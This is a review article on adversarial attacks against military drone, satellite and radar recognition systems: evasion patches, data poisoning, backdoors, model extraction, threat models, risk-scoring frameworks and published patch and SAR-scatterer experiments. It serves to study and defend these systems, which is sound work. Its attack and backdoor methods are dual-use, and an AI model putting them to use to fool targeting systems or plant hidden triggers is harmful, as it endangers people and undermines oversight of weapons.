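# Adversarial machine learning against military sensors and robots: threat models and evidence since 2019

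## How machine learning reads sensor data, and how it can be fooled

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an opponent can make a trained computer model fail, and how to build models that resist such attacks. Engineers train a model on thousands or millions of labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, known as weights, until its answers match the labels. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter while keeping it readable. The field drew wide attention ten years later, after Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition, misidentify photographs altered too faintly for a person to notice.

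Armed forces now use neural networks to search drone video and satellite images, to follow moving targets, and to steer some weapons on their final approach. How an opponent can interfere with these systems depends on where the learned model sits in the system and how the surrounding software uses its output.

### One image, from camera to reviewer

Software receives each frame from a drone's video camera as a grid of numbers, with a few brightness values for each pixel. It scales the grid to the size the detector requires and passes it to the object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image. The detector gives each box a class, such as "radar vehicle", and a confidence score. Detectors often produce several overlapping boxes for one object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and drops its near-duplicates.

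The boxes then go to a tracker, software that follows an object from frame to frame by matching boxes in the new frame to boxes in the previous one. Researchers have usually tested trackers with the target already marked in the first frame, but a real anti-drone system must first find its target, as *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) points out. *Project SCOUT* (2026), which describes an interceptor drone for guarding a perimeter, times six stages between the frame and the flight controls: handing over the frame, preparing it, running the model, merging boxes and linking them into tracks, discarding outliers, and publishing the result. The detector runs in the third stage, and the later stages work only from its output.

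The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplies software that runs on board drones and converts the box around a detected target in an image into a position on the ground. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains the method. The software stores the real dimensions of each class of target and calculates how far away an object of that size must be to fill the box. Estimates from single frames were off by 0.5 to 5 percent, while a running average, weighted by confidence, came within 1 to 2 metres of the true position. Because the assumed size depends on the class, an attacker who causes a wrong label can also cause a wrong distance estimate.

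Many systems add sensor fusion, which combines the outputs of several sensors into one judgement. *Enhancing Low-Altitude Airspace Security* (2025) distinguishes two types. Pixel-level fusion aligns and merges images, such as those from an ordinary and an infrared camera, before any detector runs. Decision-level fusion runs detection on each image first, then merges the resulting classes, positions and confidences. With decision-level fusion, an attacker who misleads the ordinary camera's detector still faces the infrared detector, though how much protection this gives depends on how the software resolves disagreements between the two.

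A person is usually at the end of the chain. In the US military, that person often uses the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources and draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones. The article also cites an official's figure of up to 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Maven now has more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January 2026, and that a Pentagon official credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran.

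A reviewer working at that pace relies on the boxes the detector draws. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home; the US military rejected his claim. No opponent had tampered with anything, but the case shows that a detector's box can lead to an attack. The opposite error, a missed object, is harder to notice because the reviewer has no box to question.

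Militaries also use learned detectors in intelligence analysis and drone strikes. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency buys automated detection of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars in satellite images, with results due within hours of collection (Taylor, 2025, *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*). In Ukraine, according to Resilience Media, drones running software from the firm Auterion have used optical recognition to strike Russian tanks after jamming cut them off from their operators.

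### The ALMA test

A test in Sweden in January 2026 ran nearly the whole chain on one small aircraft. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors is developing a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it searches for a target, called ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition). With Scaleout's software on board, the drone flew over a snow-covered range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

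The headlines claimed more than the details support. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes that people set the mission's parameters and started it, with a pilot in reserve. The radio link also stayed up throughout. Tom's Hardware reports that the software did not need the link, but a flight under jamming would have been stronger evidence. "NATO-backed" refers to a place in the alliance's DIANA accelerator for start-ups and 100,000 euros of development money, and no procurement order has followed.

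Scaleout's engineering account describes a different flight, also at Karlskoga, at −18 °C, with a small detector called YOLOv8 Nano on a cheap onboard computer. The camera delivered 30 frames a second, and the model needed about 30 milliseconds to process each one, during which the drone, flying at roughly 20 metres a second, travelled about 60 centimetres. When the detector lost the target, the drone flew on to the target's last known position and kept searching. Spoiling one frame would therefore gain an attacker almost nothing against such a design. The attacker would have to keep the detector failing as the drone closes in and the view changes. None of these accounts mentions any attempt to mislead the detector, so the flights are evidence that the chain works on a small airframe, but they do not show how it would fare against an opponent who had studied it.

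### Four attacks, three levels of knowledge

An evasion attack targets a model already in use by changing what it senses. For example, a pattern on a vehicle's roof can stop the detector from drawing a box around the vehicle. Engineers call the altered input an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden rule in the model that takes effect only when a chosen trigger is present, which makes it hard to find by ordinary testing. Poisoned data is one way to plant a backdoor. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by querying it and learning from its outputs, often to prepare for an evasion attack.

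Poisoning is a more plausible battlefield threat if units retrain their models on what they photograph in the field, as Scaleout proposes. The opponent has no access to the training computers but can influence what there is to photograph. Scaleout evidently takes the risk seriously, since its *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* lists a toolkit that simulates data poisoning and backdoors.

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, and the learned weights. A white-box attacker has all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of model but not the weights or the original data, and collects similar data to train a substitute model, called a surrogate. A black-box attacker knows none of the internals and can at most send queries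 and read the answers. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards institute, also separates evasion from poisoning and white-box from black-box attacks.

White-box experiments test the worst case, so their success rates are better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Biggio and Roli object that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and can guess from its task what kind of pictures it was trained on. An army that knows a drone searches for missile launchers can photograph launchers to collect similar images.

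### The arithmetic of a small change

Evasion has a compact mathematical statement. Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the model and δ (delta) the change that the attacker adds. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The bound ε (epsilon) keeps the change small enough that a person would not notice it. The attack holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights and lower the loss, so a method that is good at training networks is also good at finding their mistakes.

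A tiny ε can be enough to fool a classifier because small changes to many pixels add up. Consider a toy classifier that multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "vehicle" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and for a certain image the total is 0.8. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital picture. The attacker darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0. The total falls from 0.8 to −0.2, so the classifier no longer outputs "vehicle".

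Random noise of the same strength would hardly matter because its effects mostly cancel. It typically shifts the output by about 0.03, some thirty times less than the attack does. The attack does more damage because its changes all push the output in the same direction, which the attacker can arrange by knowing the signs of the weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Each change stays the same size, but the combined effect can grow with the number of inputs, and images have many inputs. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a matching condition. A small change can flip a linear classifier's decision when the score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of squared weights). In the toy case, the score is 0.8 and that length is about 3.2.

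The toy linear case shows how small changes can add up, but real detectors are not linear, so it does not settle why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a deep network behaves like a linear function close to a given image, and found it unusually non-linear in the directions that a standard attack takes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that even linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports no consensus on the cause of the vulnerability.

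### Transfer, and the difference a patch makes

An opponent will seldom have the weights of an enemy's detector, so the practical threat depends on transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also works on another. Suppose the earlier toy case has a second classifier with weights of the same size, whose signs match those of the first on 950 of the 1,000 pixels. The change designed for the first model lowers the second one's score by 0.9, enough to flip a score of 0.8. With 800 matching signs, the score falls by only 0.6 and the attack fails, and with 500 the score does not change.

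One proposed explanation for why separately built networks make the same mistakes, which *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* reviews, is that images contain "non-robust features", faint patterns that correlate with a class in the data but that people don't use. Experimenters have trained a classifier only on adversarial examples, and it still learned to tell the classes apart. If the patterns belong to the data, models that learn from similar pictures will tend to pick up the same ones, and an attack on one model will often work on another, though how often has to be measured by experiment.

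An attacker using faint noise over a whole image must add it inside the computer, after the camera has recorded the scene (a digital attack), because haze, distance and the camera's own noise would swamp a change of 0.01 painted on a real vehicle. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that misleads a vision model by changing pixels by any amount, but only within one area. In the toy case, changing ten pixels all the way from black to white, or the reverse, each in the harmful direction, shifts the score by 10 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.0, exactly as much as the faint change to all thousand. A patch can be part of a physical attack, one that changes the scene the sensor records. However, people can see the patch, and it has to work at every angle and distance from which the drone might view it.

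### Jamming, spoofing, camouflage and bad weather

Many other things can make a drone miss its target, including jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, and GPS spoofing, which sends a receiver counterfeit satellite signals so that it computes a false position. Both work just as well on equipment with no learned model. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, by Kott and Stump (2019) of the US Army Research Laboratory, lists jamming, deception and malware as separate threats to battlefield machines, places adversarial learning under deception, and calls malware perhaps the most dangerous threat.

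Ordinary camouflage and decoys are designed to deceive human eyes. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the inflatable tanks that the Allies set out before D-Day to convince German reconnaissance that they would land at Calais. Those decoys had to look like tanks, but an adversarial pattern need not look like anything because its designer tunes it against a model. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, can occur without an opponent. For example, heavy fog and low-contrast snow caused problems for the detector in Scaleout's Karlskoga flight.

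A fair working test for an adversarial change is whether somebody used the model, or a stand-in for it, to choose the change, and whether an arbitrary change of the same size and visibility would have done less harm. Experimenters can run that comparison, but someone looking at footage of a drone that flew past a tank generally cannot.

Even so, these categories overlap. The same camouflage can deceive both soldiers and detectors. An adversarial example is, in a sense, a distribution shift that an opponent has chosen for its effect. *Banshee* (2026) describes using sound against gimbal-stabilised cameras to make a visual tracker switch targets, so that interference with the hardware causes an error in the tracking software. GPS spoofing can also affect software that combines the false position with other sensor data. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles,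 includes research on such attacks. Jamming contributes indirectly by giving armies a reason to move decisions from a distant operator to a model on the aircraft, which exposes more decisions to possible evasion attacks.

### Why the military literature starts in 2019

Until 2019 the research dealt mostly with spam, malware and photographs of everyday objects. On 6 February 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It would start with models that read images, then move on to video, audio and combinations of sensors. The programme's manager, Hava Siegelmann, said in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), "We've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". The same month, Kott and Stump wrote that people had at first found fooled image classifiers amusing, and that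 later work had shown that the attacks worked in real surroundings and without inside knowledge of the model. Also in 2019, the Belfer Center listed the military among the most exposed areas in its report, and NIST drafted a first common vocabulary for the field.

MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (21 October 2019) asked what would happen if someone used such techniques on attack drones or on software that analyses satellite images. Its examples were a Tesla that steered towards oncoming traffic after lane markings were altered, and a model turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. DARPA and the Belfer Center both illustrated the danger with a doctored stop sign. These examples were all civilian, and the 2019 case for a military threat was inferred from them.

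## Threat models: what the attacker wants, knows and can reach

A threat model is a written description of the attacker a system has to withstand. For a learned system, it covers the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, access, budget and need for stealth. An attack's success rate means little without a threat model. An attacker who makes a detector miss 90 percent of tanks by using the model's weights to edit the image file poses a different danger from one who does it with paint and guesses about the model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act on learned models, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, because the success of a planted backdoor and the damage from a patch measure different risks.

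*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) states its threat model unusually fully. It simulates an attack on software that recognises vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which a moving radar builds from echoes collected along its flight path. The attacker wants the software to misclassify a tank. The attacker can place a limited number of corner reflectors, which send radar pulses back towards their source, on and around the tank, but cannot tamper with the radar or its data. In the white-box version, the attacker also has the recognition model's weights. Stealth matters less than with photographs, since people find radar images hard to read. Unlike earlier simulations, *SAIPAS* does not assume that the attacker knows the angle from which the radar will view the tank, which few tank crews could count on knowing.

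*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) grades stealth by what the attacker may show the model. Under the strictest rule, people must not be able to tell the altered input from a given original. A looser rule requires only that the input look unsuspicious to a person, and the loosest allows any input. A launcher crew facing a fully automatic drone works under something close to the loosest rule, but if an analyst watches the video, whatever the crew puts on the launcher has to look as if it belongs there.

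Gilmer's group also asks who moves first. If the attacker must settle on a pattern before the defender trains the model, the defender can collect examples of the pattern and train on them. The attacker has the advantage when the model is fielded first and can be studied, though in a long war each side will have chances to respond to the other.

### Six military goals

To hide a target, an attacker needs the detector to draw no box, or a box with a harmless label. Researchers call this an untargeted attack because many different errors will do. The difficulty is to keep the target hidden for as long as the drone watches, as in the Karlskoga flight. A drone filming at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 pictures in an hour of circling.

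Creating false targets is in some ways easier. The attacker must make the detector report one particular class, but can choose the object, place and time, and discard any decoy that fails in trials.

An army can paint its own trucks so that the enemy's detector labels them as civilian or friendly. It is harder to make that detector label civilians or the enemy's own vehicles as hostile, because the attacker does not control how they look. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (Alhajjar, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones. To cause that error, an opponent would probably need access to the training data or the sensor link.

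An attacker who wants to steer a robot must cause a series of errors that add up to a path, not just a wrong label, and each error must arrive in time to affect the next movement. *DASH* (2025) models a team of ground robots, AI agents and human analysts, and includes an attacker who sends the robots false sensor data over their wireless links.

An attacker can also try to exhaust the people who review the system's output by flooding them with detections to check and correct. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, lists this as spamming with "chaff data". At Maven's reported rate of up to 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, ten reviewers sharing the work would have 36 seconds for each recommendation, or 18 seconds if decoys doubled the number.

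An attacker who wants to destroy trust in a system needs to cause only enough failures to make users doubt its other outputs. According to MITRE, the victim then wastes time and money on repairs and on doing by hand the work the system was meant to automate. If a commander switches off a detector after two bad mistakes, the enemy gains much of what a perfect evasion attack would have achieved.

Researchers have studied attacks that make a model produce wrong outputs far more than attacks that make a system slow or unavailable. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) gathers published attacks on machine learning into a dataset. More than 80 percent of its records concern the integrity of a model's outputs, and only 4 percent concern availability.

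### Five routes into a closed network

Many academic black-box attacks depend on querying the model, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Outsiders cannot query a model on a closed military network, so an opponent has to find another way to attack it.

An attacker can always alter the scene in front of the camera, and network security cannot prevent it. Alhajjar observes that armies most want to send autonomous machines where soldiers would be at greatest risk, which is also where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. However, the attacker lacks feedback. A crew that lays a pattern over its launcher cannot see whether the drone's detector still recognized it. If no attack follows, the pattern may have worked, or an analyst may have found the launcher and decided to wait.

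An attacker who breaks into the sensor link could alter the images, which would make the faint digital changes in the toy example usable. Encryption and authentication make this harder, as does onboard processing, because the detector then analyzes the frame before anything is sent by radio. An attacker with that much control might simply replay earlier footage of an empty field instead of altering images.

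An attacker can also work through the training data, though this is slower. In *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2020) explains that an opponent could mislead a spy drone without touching it, by altering public data that its developers use as a starting point. Lohn also describes how a hacker can set a false precedent by first distributing a harmless program that resembles the planned malware, so that an antivirus model learns to treat such programs as safe. An opposing army could try the same thing against a detector that a unit retrains on its own field images, by leaving harmless objects in view for weeks.

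The attacker would have only partial control, however, because the drone's owner labels the objects that the army on the ground supplies. NIST treats the lack of control over labels as a separate restriction and calls attacks that work within it "clean-label" poisoning. Backdoors are more demanding still, since the attacker usually has to corrupt the training data and later put the trigger in front of the sensor.

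The supply chain matters because a closed network still runs software that people wrote outside it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reports that investigators found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others turned up a year later. In late 2022 somebody published a fake component of the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, and the component copied user names and system files and sent them out. A closed network would have kept those files from leaving, but it does not block an attack on a backdoored detector, because the trigger arrives through the camera.

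Defenders can verify a model's digital signature and test the model in isolation before they install it. A signature shows that nobody has changed the file since its maker signed it, but not how the maker trained it. Tests of a full-size model can also miss harmful behaviour, because small onboard computers often run compressed copies, and Smith and Ingram cite research on detectors in which the compression itself brings out that behaviour. Engineers therefore need to test the version that the aircraft will run.

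A captured drone may contain the model. If the captors can read the weights, they become white-box attackers. They can test an attack on their own copy without the owner noticing and then, as MITRE points out, use it against every device that runs the same model. Encrypted storage, automatic erasure or a hard crash may keep them from getting the weights. After the owner installs a new version, the captured model is only a surrogate, and an attack developed on it has to transfer to the new version.

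*AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) considers model extraction by malicious machines on a military network, such as captured or compromised computers. Several existing defences check each client's queries separately for odd patterns, so a group of machines could avoid detection by dividing the queries among themselves.

### Four frameworks and what they leave out

NIST classifies attacks by whether they damage a system's availability, the integrity of its outputs, or the privacy of its data and model. It also lists the attacker's possible capabilities, which are control over the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs during use, and the ability to send queries. The attacker's control over labels may be limited. The scheme groups together attacks that differ in important ways for weapons and ISR. Hiding a launcher and making a school bus look like one are both integrity violations,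 and an attacker who edits pixels and one who paints a roof both control the inputs. NIST does not recommend how much risk to accept, and it leaves conventional hacking to other taxonomies.

The MITRE catalogue is organised around the steps of an operation, with sixteen tactics that include reconnaissance, initial access and impact. Each technique has a maturity label of "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", where "realized" means that someone has used it in a real incident. The catalogue suits military use in that it covers physical access to the place where a model gathers its data. Its list of external harms is less suitable because it includes financial, reputational, societal and user harm and the theft of intellectual property, but not failing to detect a launcher or striking the wrong vehicle.

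Shapira and colleagues designed FRAME to give the owner of a system a ranked list of risks. The owner answers a questionnaire about one threat actor at a time, such as an employee or an outsider. For each type of attack, the method multiplies a feasibility score F by a success rate S taken from published experiments, once for digital attacks (d) and once for physical ones (p). It combines the two into an overall likelihood:

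L = 1 − (1 − F_d × S_d) × (1 − F_p × S_p)

The risk score is L times an impact score times 10, capped at 10. Suppose that altering a drone's image data has a feasibility of 0.1 and a published success rate of 90 percent, while a painted pattern has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 40 percent. Then L is 1 − 0.91 × 0.68, or about 0.38, and an impact of 1 gives a risk score of 3.8. If the pattern works only 10 percent of the time over snow, the score falls to 1.6.

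Much depends on S, as these invented numbers show, but the literature is a weak source for it. Published experiments seldom match a particular drone, altitude and season, and when none does, FRAME uses less similar ones. A language model extracted the success rates from the papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. Digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every domain in the dataset, so an analyst who uses a digital rate for a painted vehicle will probably overstate the danger.

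RAND, an American policy research institute, has proposed a scheme that starts from a system's weaknesses instead of the attacks on it. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identify 31 classes of vulnerability, rate those in training data as the greatest overall risk, and conclude that developers can only partly patch many of the 31. They want clear standards for adding such weaknesses to the catalogues that engineers already use for software flaws. This would help a ministry buying equipment, because a listed weakness stays relevant whoever the enemy is. But the scheme covers generative AI, which produces text and images, and not the object detectors and trackers in most published military examples.

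An analyst could complete all four exercises without ever comparing an attack on the model with throwing a tarpaulin over the target.

### The cheapest route

Gilmer and colleagues based their 2018 complaint on that comparison. They looked at the scenarios researchers used to justify their work and asked whether a person with the stated goal would choose the stated method. In the most common scenario, small alterations to a stop sign would make self-driving cars crash. Somebody who wanted that result could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle.

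"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" counted well over fifty papers on defences that assume the attacker is given a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly. It found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need the alteration to be undetectable. Often the attacker need not alter anything, because every model makes some mistakes on ordinary images and the attacker can wait for one. The paper calls this the "test set attack".

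Later evidence from outside the military supports them. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. MITRE labels manual modification of an input as "realized", but optimisation against a known model and transfer from a surrogate model only as "demonstrated". Smith and Ingram think it is often more practical to hack the software around a model than to calculate an adversarial input, provided the attacker has access to the computers, which is hard to get on a closed network. For the military case, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, judged many attacks designed to hide objects to be operationally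 infeasible.

The argument for worst-case tests is that they show what attackers with less access may be able to do later. White-box results set an upper limit, and attacks that only a white-box attacker can carry out this year may be open to others next year, after a drone goes down intact, a contractor leaks the weights or surrogate models improve. Weapons can stay in service for decades, which leaves time for all of this to happen.

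Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, partly dissented in it. He argued that, for security, the frequency of ordinary errors matters less than whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them, and expect several models to share them. Repeatability matters in surveillance because a drone may pass over the same target many times. Suppose a detector misses an uncovered launcher on one pass in ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is one in 100,000. A pattern that hides the launcher on nine passes in ten raises that chance to 59 percent. Real misses are not independent, since one shadow can hide a launcher all afternoon, but relying on chance misses is still a poor plan against repeated passes.

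The worst-case argument has a limit, because a test bounds an attacker's success only for the kinds of change it includes. Testing a military detector only against faint noise, for example, does not show how well it handles tarpaulins. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defended classifier for handwritten digits, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break with small changes. When they altered only background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit legible, its accuracy fell to zero. When they drew a line at a random angle across the image, they needed a median of six queries to find an error.

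Hardening a model also often lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Gilmer's group reproduces a comparison in which a hardened classifier was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. That figure applies to one model and one type of attack, but the same calculation could give different results for a detector used over a front line and one that counts ships in a friendly port.

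### A parked launcher and three attackers

In a hypothetical case, a missile launcher is parked at the edge of a wood for three days. A drone with an ordinary camera and an onboard detector passes over several times a day and sends its detections over a closed network to a reviewer. The launcher's side wants to prevent any detection from leading to a strike before the launcher moves. Its chances depend on whether the crew has help from specialists with only open sources, specialists with a captured drone, or an insider in the drone's organisation.

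| Attacker | Knowledge and access | What the attacker could attempt | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source specialists | Published detectors, public photographs, the ground around the launcher | Nets and decoys; a pattern designed on a surrogate model | Poor transfer; an infrared or radar sensor; a reviewer who notices the pattern; retraining on pictures of it |
| Holders of a captured drone | The same, plus the onboard model if they can read the storage | A pattern tuned and tested on the real detector | Encryption or erasure; a model update; a second model that the drone does not carry |
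| Insider | Training data, model files or detections, depending on the job | Planting a backdoor; leaking the weights; deleting detections; passing on flight times | Access controls; audit logs; separation of duties; independent tests of each new model |

The open-source specialists have the hardest technical task and the least information about whether their attempts are working. A net and two decoys would probably serve them better than a calculated pattern, because neither requires guessing the right model. The pattern might still be worth adding if it costs little and doesn't make the launcher easier for a person to spot.

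A captured drone gives the specialists knowledge of the model and, if it still flies, feedback that the scene alone does not give. They can send it over their own launcher at different heights and times of day and see what it detects. Their advantage lasts until the next model update, so the drone's owner has good reason to assume that every lost aircraft is in enemy hands. Redundancy would also help, and Lohn recommends it as the most promising protection, but warns that attackers can sometimes defeat several components at once or find one on which all the others depend.

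*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which builds on MITRE's catalogue, defines an insider as someone whose position lets them read, add or change data within the permitted process. Most of the controls in the table's last row come from its list. The method assesses whether an attack is feasible under those controls, but not how likely anyone is to try it.

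A backdoor would be an awkward choice for this insider. The poisoned data must get through labelling and review, the organisation must train and field a new model, and the crew must then display the right trigger, all before the launcher moves. An insider who knows the flight times could instead send them to the crew, who would drive the launcher under the trees before each pass.

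## Digital experiments on satellite images, radar and radio signals

In a digital experiment, researchers alter the data on a computer, so nobody has to paint a vehicle or fly an aircraft. The method is inexpensive and exact. It can show that a model has a weakness and how small a change exposes it, but not that an opponent could get that change into the data of a real sensor. To do so with a camera, the opponent would have to reproduce the computed pattern in paint on metal. The step is harder with radar and radio, because many of the changes that a computer can make to a file are physically impossible in a real signal.

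### Aircraft in photographs

In 2020 den Hollander and colleagues designed adversarial patches to hide military aircraft from a detector trained on drone surveillance footage, and varied the patches' number, size, position and vividness. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) accept that the patches worked but doubt that any military would use them, because they stood out to the human eye and some were so large that they extended past the edge of the aircraft, where they could not be attached.

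Wise and Plested's program therefore adjusts the patch with two kinds of step. One raises the detector's loss, and the other brings the patch's colours closer to those of the area it covers, using a measure of colour difference fitted to human vision. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector whose weights they had, on five photographs of aircraft from the public COCO collection. The aircraft were on the ground, taking off, far away, and in flight with and without cloud.

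Without a patch, the detector's mean average precision (mAP), which measures from 0 to 100 percent how well a detector finds and names objects, was 99.99 percent. The final patch cut that to 6.71 percent. A plain white square in the same place cut it to 68.64 percent, so about a third of the drop came from covering the middle of the aircraft. An older method with no limit on colour did about as well, at 7.27 percent, but its patch had a colour distance from the background of 4,347, against 2,855 for the new patch. "Imperceptible" therefore overstates how well the new patch blends in, since its colour distance is still about two thirds of the older patch's.

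Hiding the patch further quickly made it less effective. In a series of shorter runs, attacking the detector in every round gave a colour distance of 2,635 and an mAP of 10.9 percent. Attacking in every second round gave 1,809 and 36.4 percent. Attacking in every fourth round reduced the colour distance to 854 but raised the mAP to 67.6 percent, hardly better for the attacker than the white square.

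The experiment provides little evidence about attacks on satellite images. Wise and Plested made a separate patch for each photograph, and they recommend a further test on a detector the attacker does not know. Scale is also an obstacle, because at 30 centimetres per pixel a patch three metres across would occupy only ten pixels by ten, which leaves little room for a finely tuned pattern.

### How a radar image forms

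Radar images seem easier to attack than optical ones. Lemeire and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which digital attacks fooled models for synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images more often than models for optical images, and transferred better between models. But a SAR image is computed in a long process from the signals the radar receives, and an attacker on the ground can influence only those signals.

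The aircraft or satellite flies a straight path and sends out identical pulses, each sweeping across a band of frequencies. An object at distance r returns an echo after a delay of 2r/c, where c is the speed of light. As the radar moves, r changes slightly from pulse to pulse, which changes the echo's phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). The receiver stores the echoes in a grid, one line per pulse. For each position on the ground, a program then combines the echoes that match that position's pattern of delays and phases into one spot.

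Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, give formulas that show how fine the result can be:

detail along the line of sight ≈ c / 2B

detail across it ≈ c / (4f sin(φ/2))

Here B is the width of the frequency band, f is its centre, and φ is the angle through which the line of sight turns during the flight. For the radar behind the best-known public dataset, B is 0.59 gigahertz, f is 9.6 gigahertz and φ is about 3 degrees. These values give 25 and 31 centimetres. At a range of five kilometres, covering that angle requires about 250 metres of flight.

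The brightness of a spot in a radar image depends more on geometry than on colour or material. Metal corners on a vehicle look bright because they reflect the pulse straight back to the radar, while ground that the vehicle screens from the pulse stays dark. When the radar views the vehicle from another side, different parts look bright. Even a single corner appears as a small blur with faint side lobes, because the radar's bandwidth and range of viewing angles are limited.

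Objects that an attacker places on the ground can only add a sum of such blurs to the image. They generally can't produce an isolated bright pixel or faint noise spread evenly over the picture.

### From changed pixels to added reflections

Most experiments on radar recognition use the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset, which DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory collected in the 1990s. It contains images of ten vehicle types, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image is 128 by 128 pixels, with the vehicle at the centre. The standard split has 2,747 training images taken at one downward angle and 2,425 test images taken at a slightly different one. Peng and colleagues trained eight networks, which labelled 96 to 98 percent of the test images correctly.

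When the attacker had full knowledge of those networks, an attack that searches for the smallest pixel change needed to fool them succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues then passed the altered images through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and the success rate fell to 1.1 percent. Filtering was much less effective against an attack that built up smooth changes around the vehicle, whose success rate fell only from 85.6 to 77.0 percent.

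Peng's group also designed an attack that adds reflections instead of editing pixels. Seven numbers describe each added scatterer: its brightness, two coordinates, length, orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and viewing angle. The program adjusts these numbers to raise the model's loss without making any scatterer brighter than the target. On average, one scatterer fooled the eight networks 53.7 percent of the time, two 77.1 percent and three 87.2 percent. After median filtering, an ordinary processing step, three scatterers still succeeded 62.7 percent of the time.

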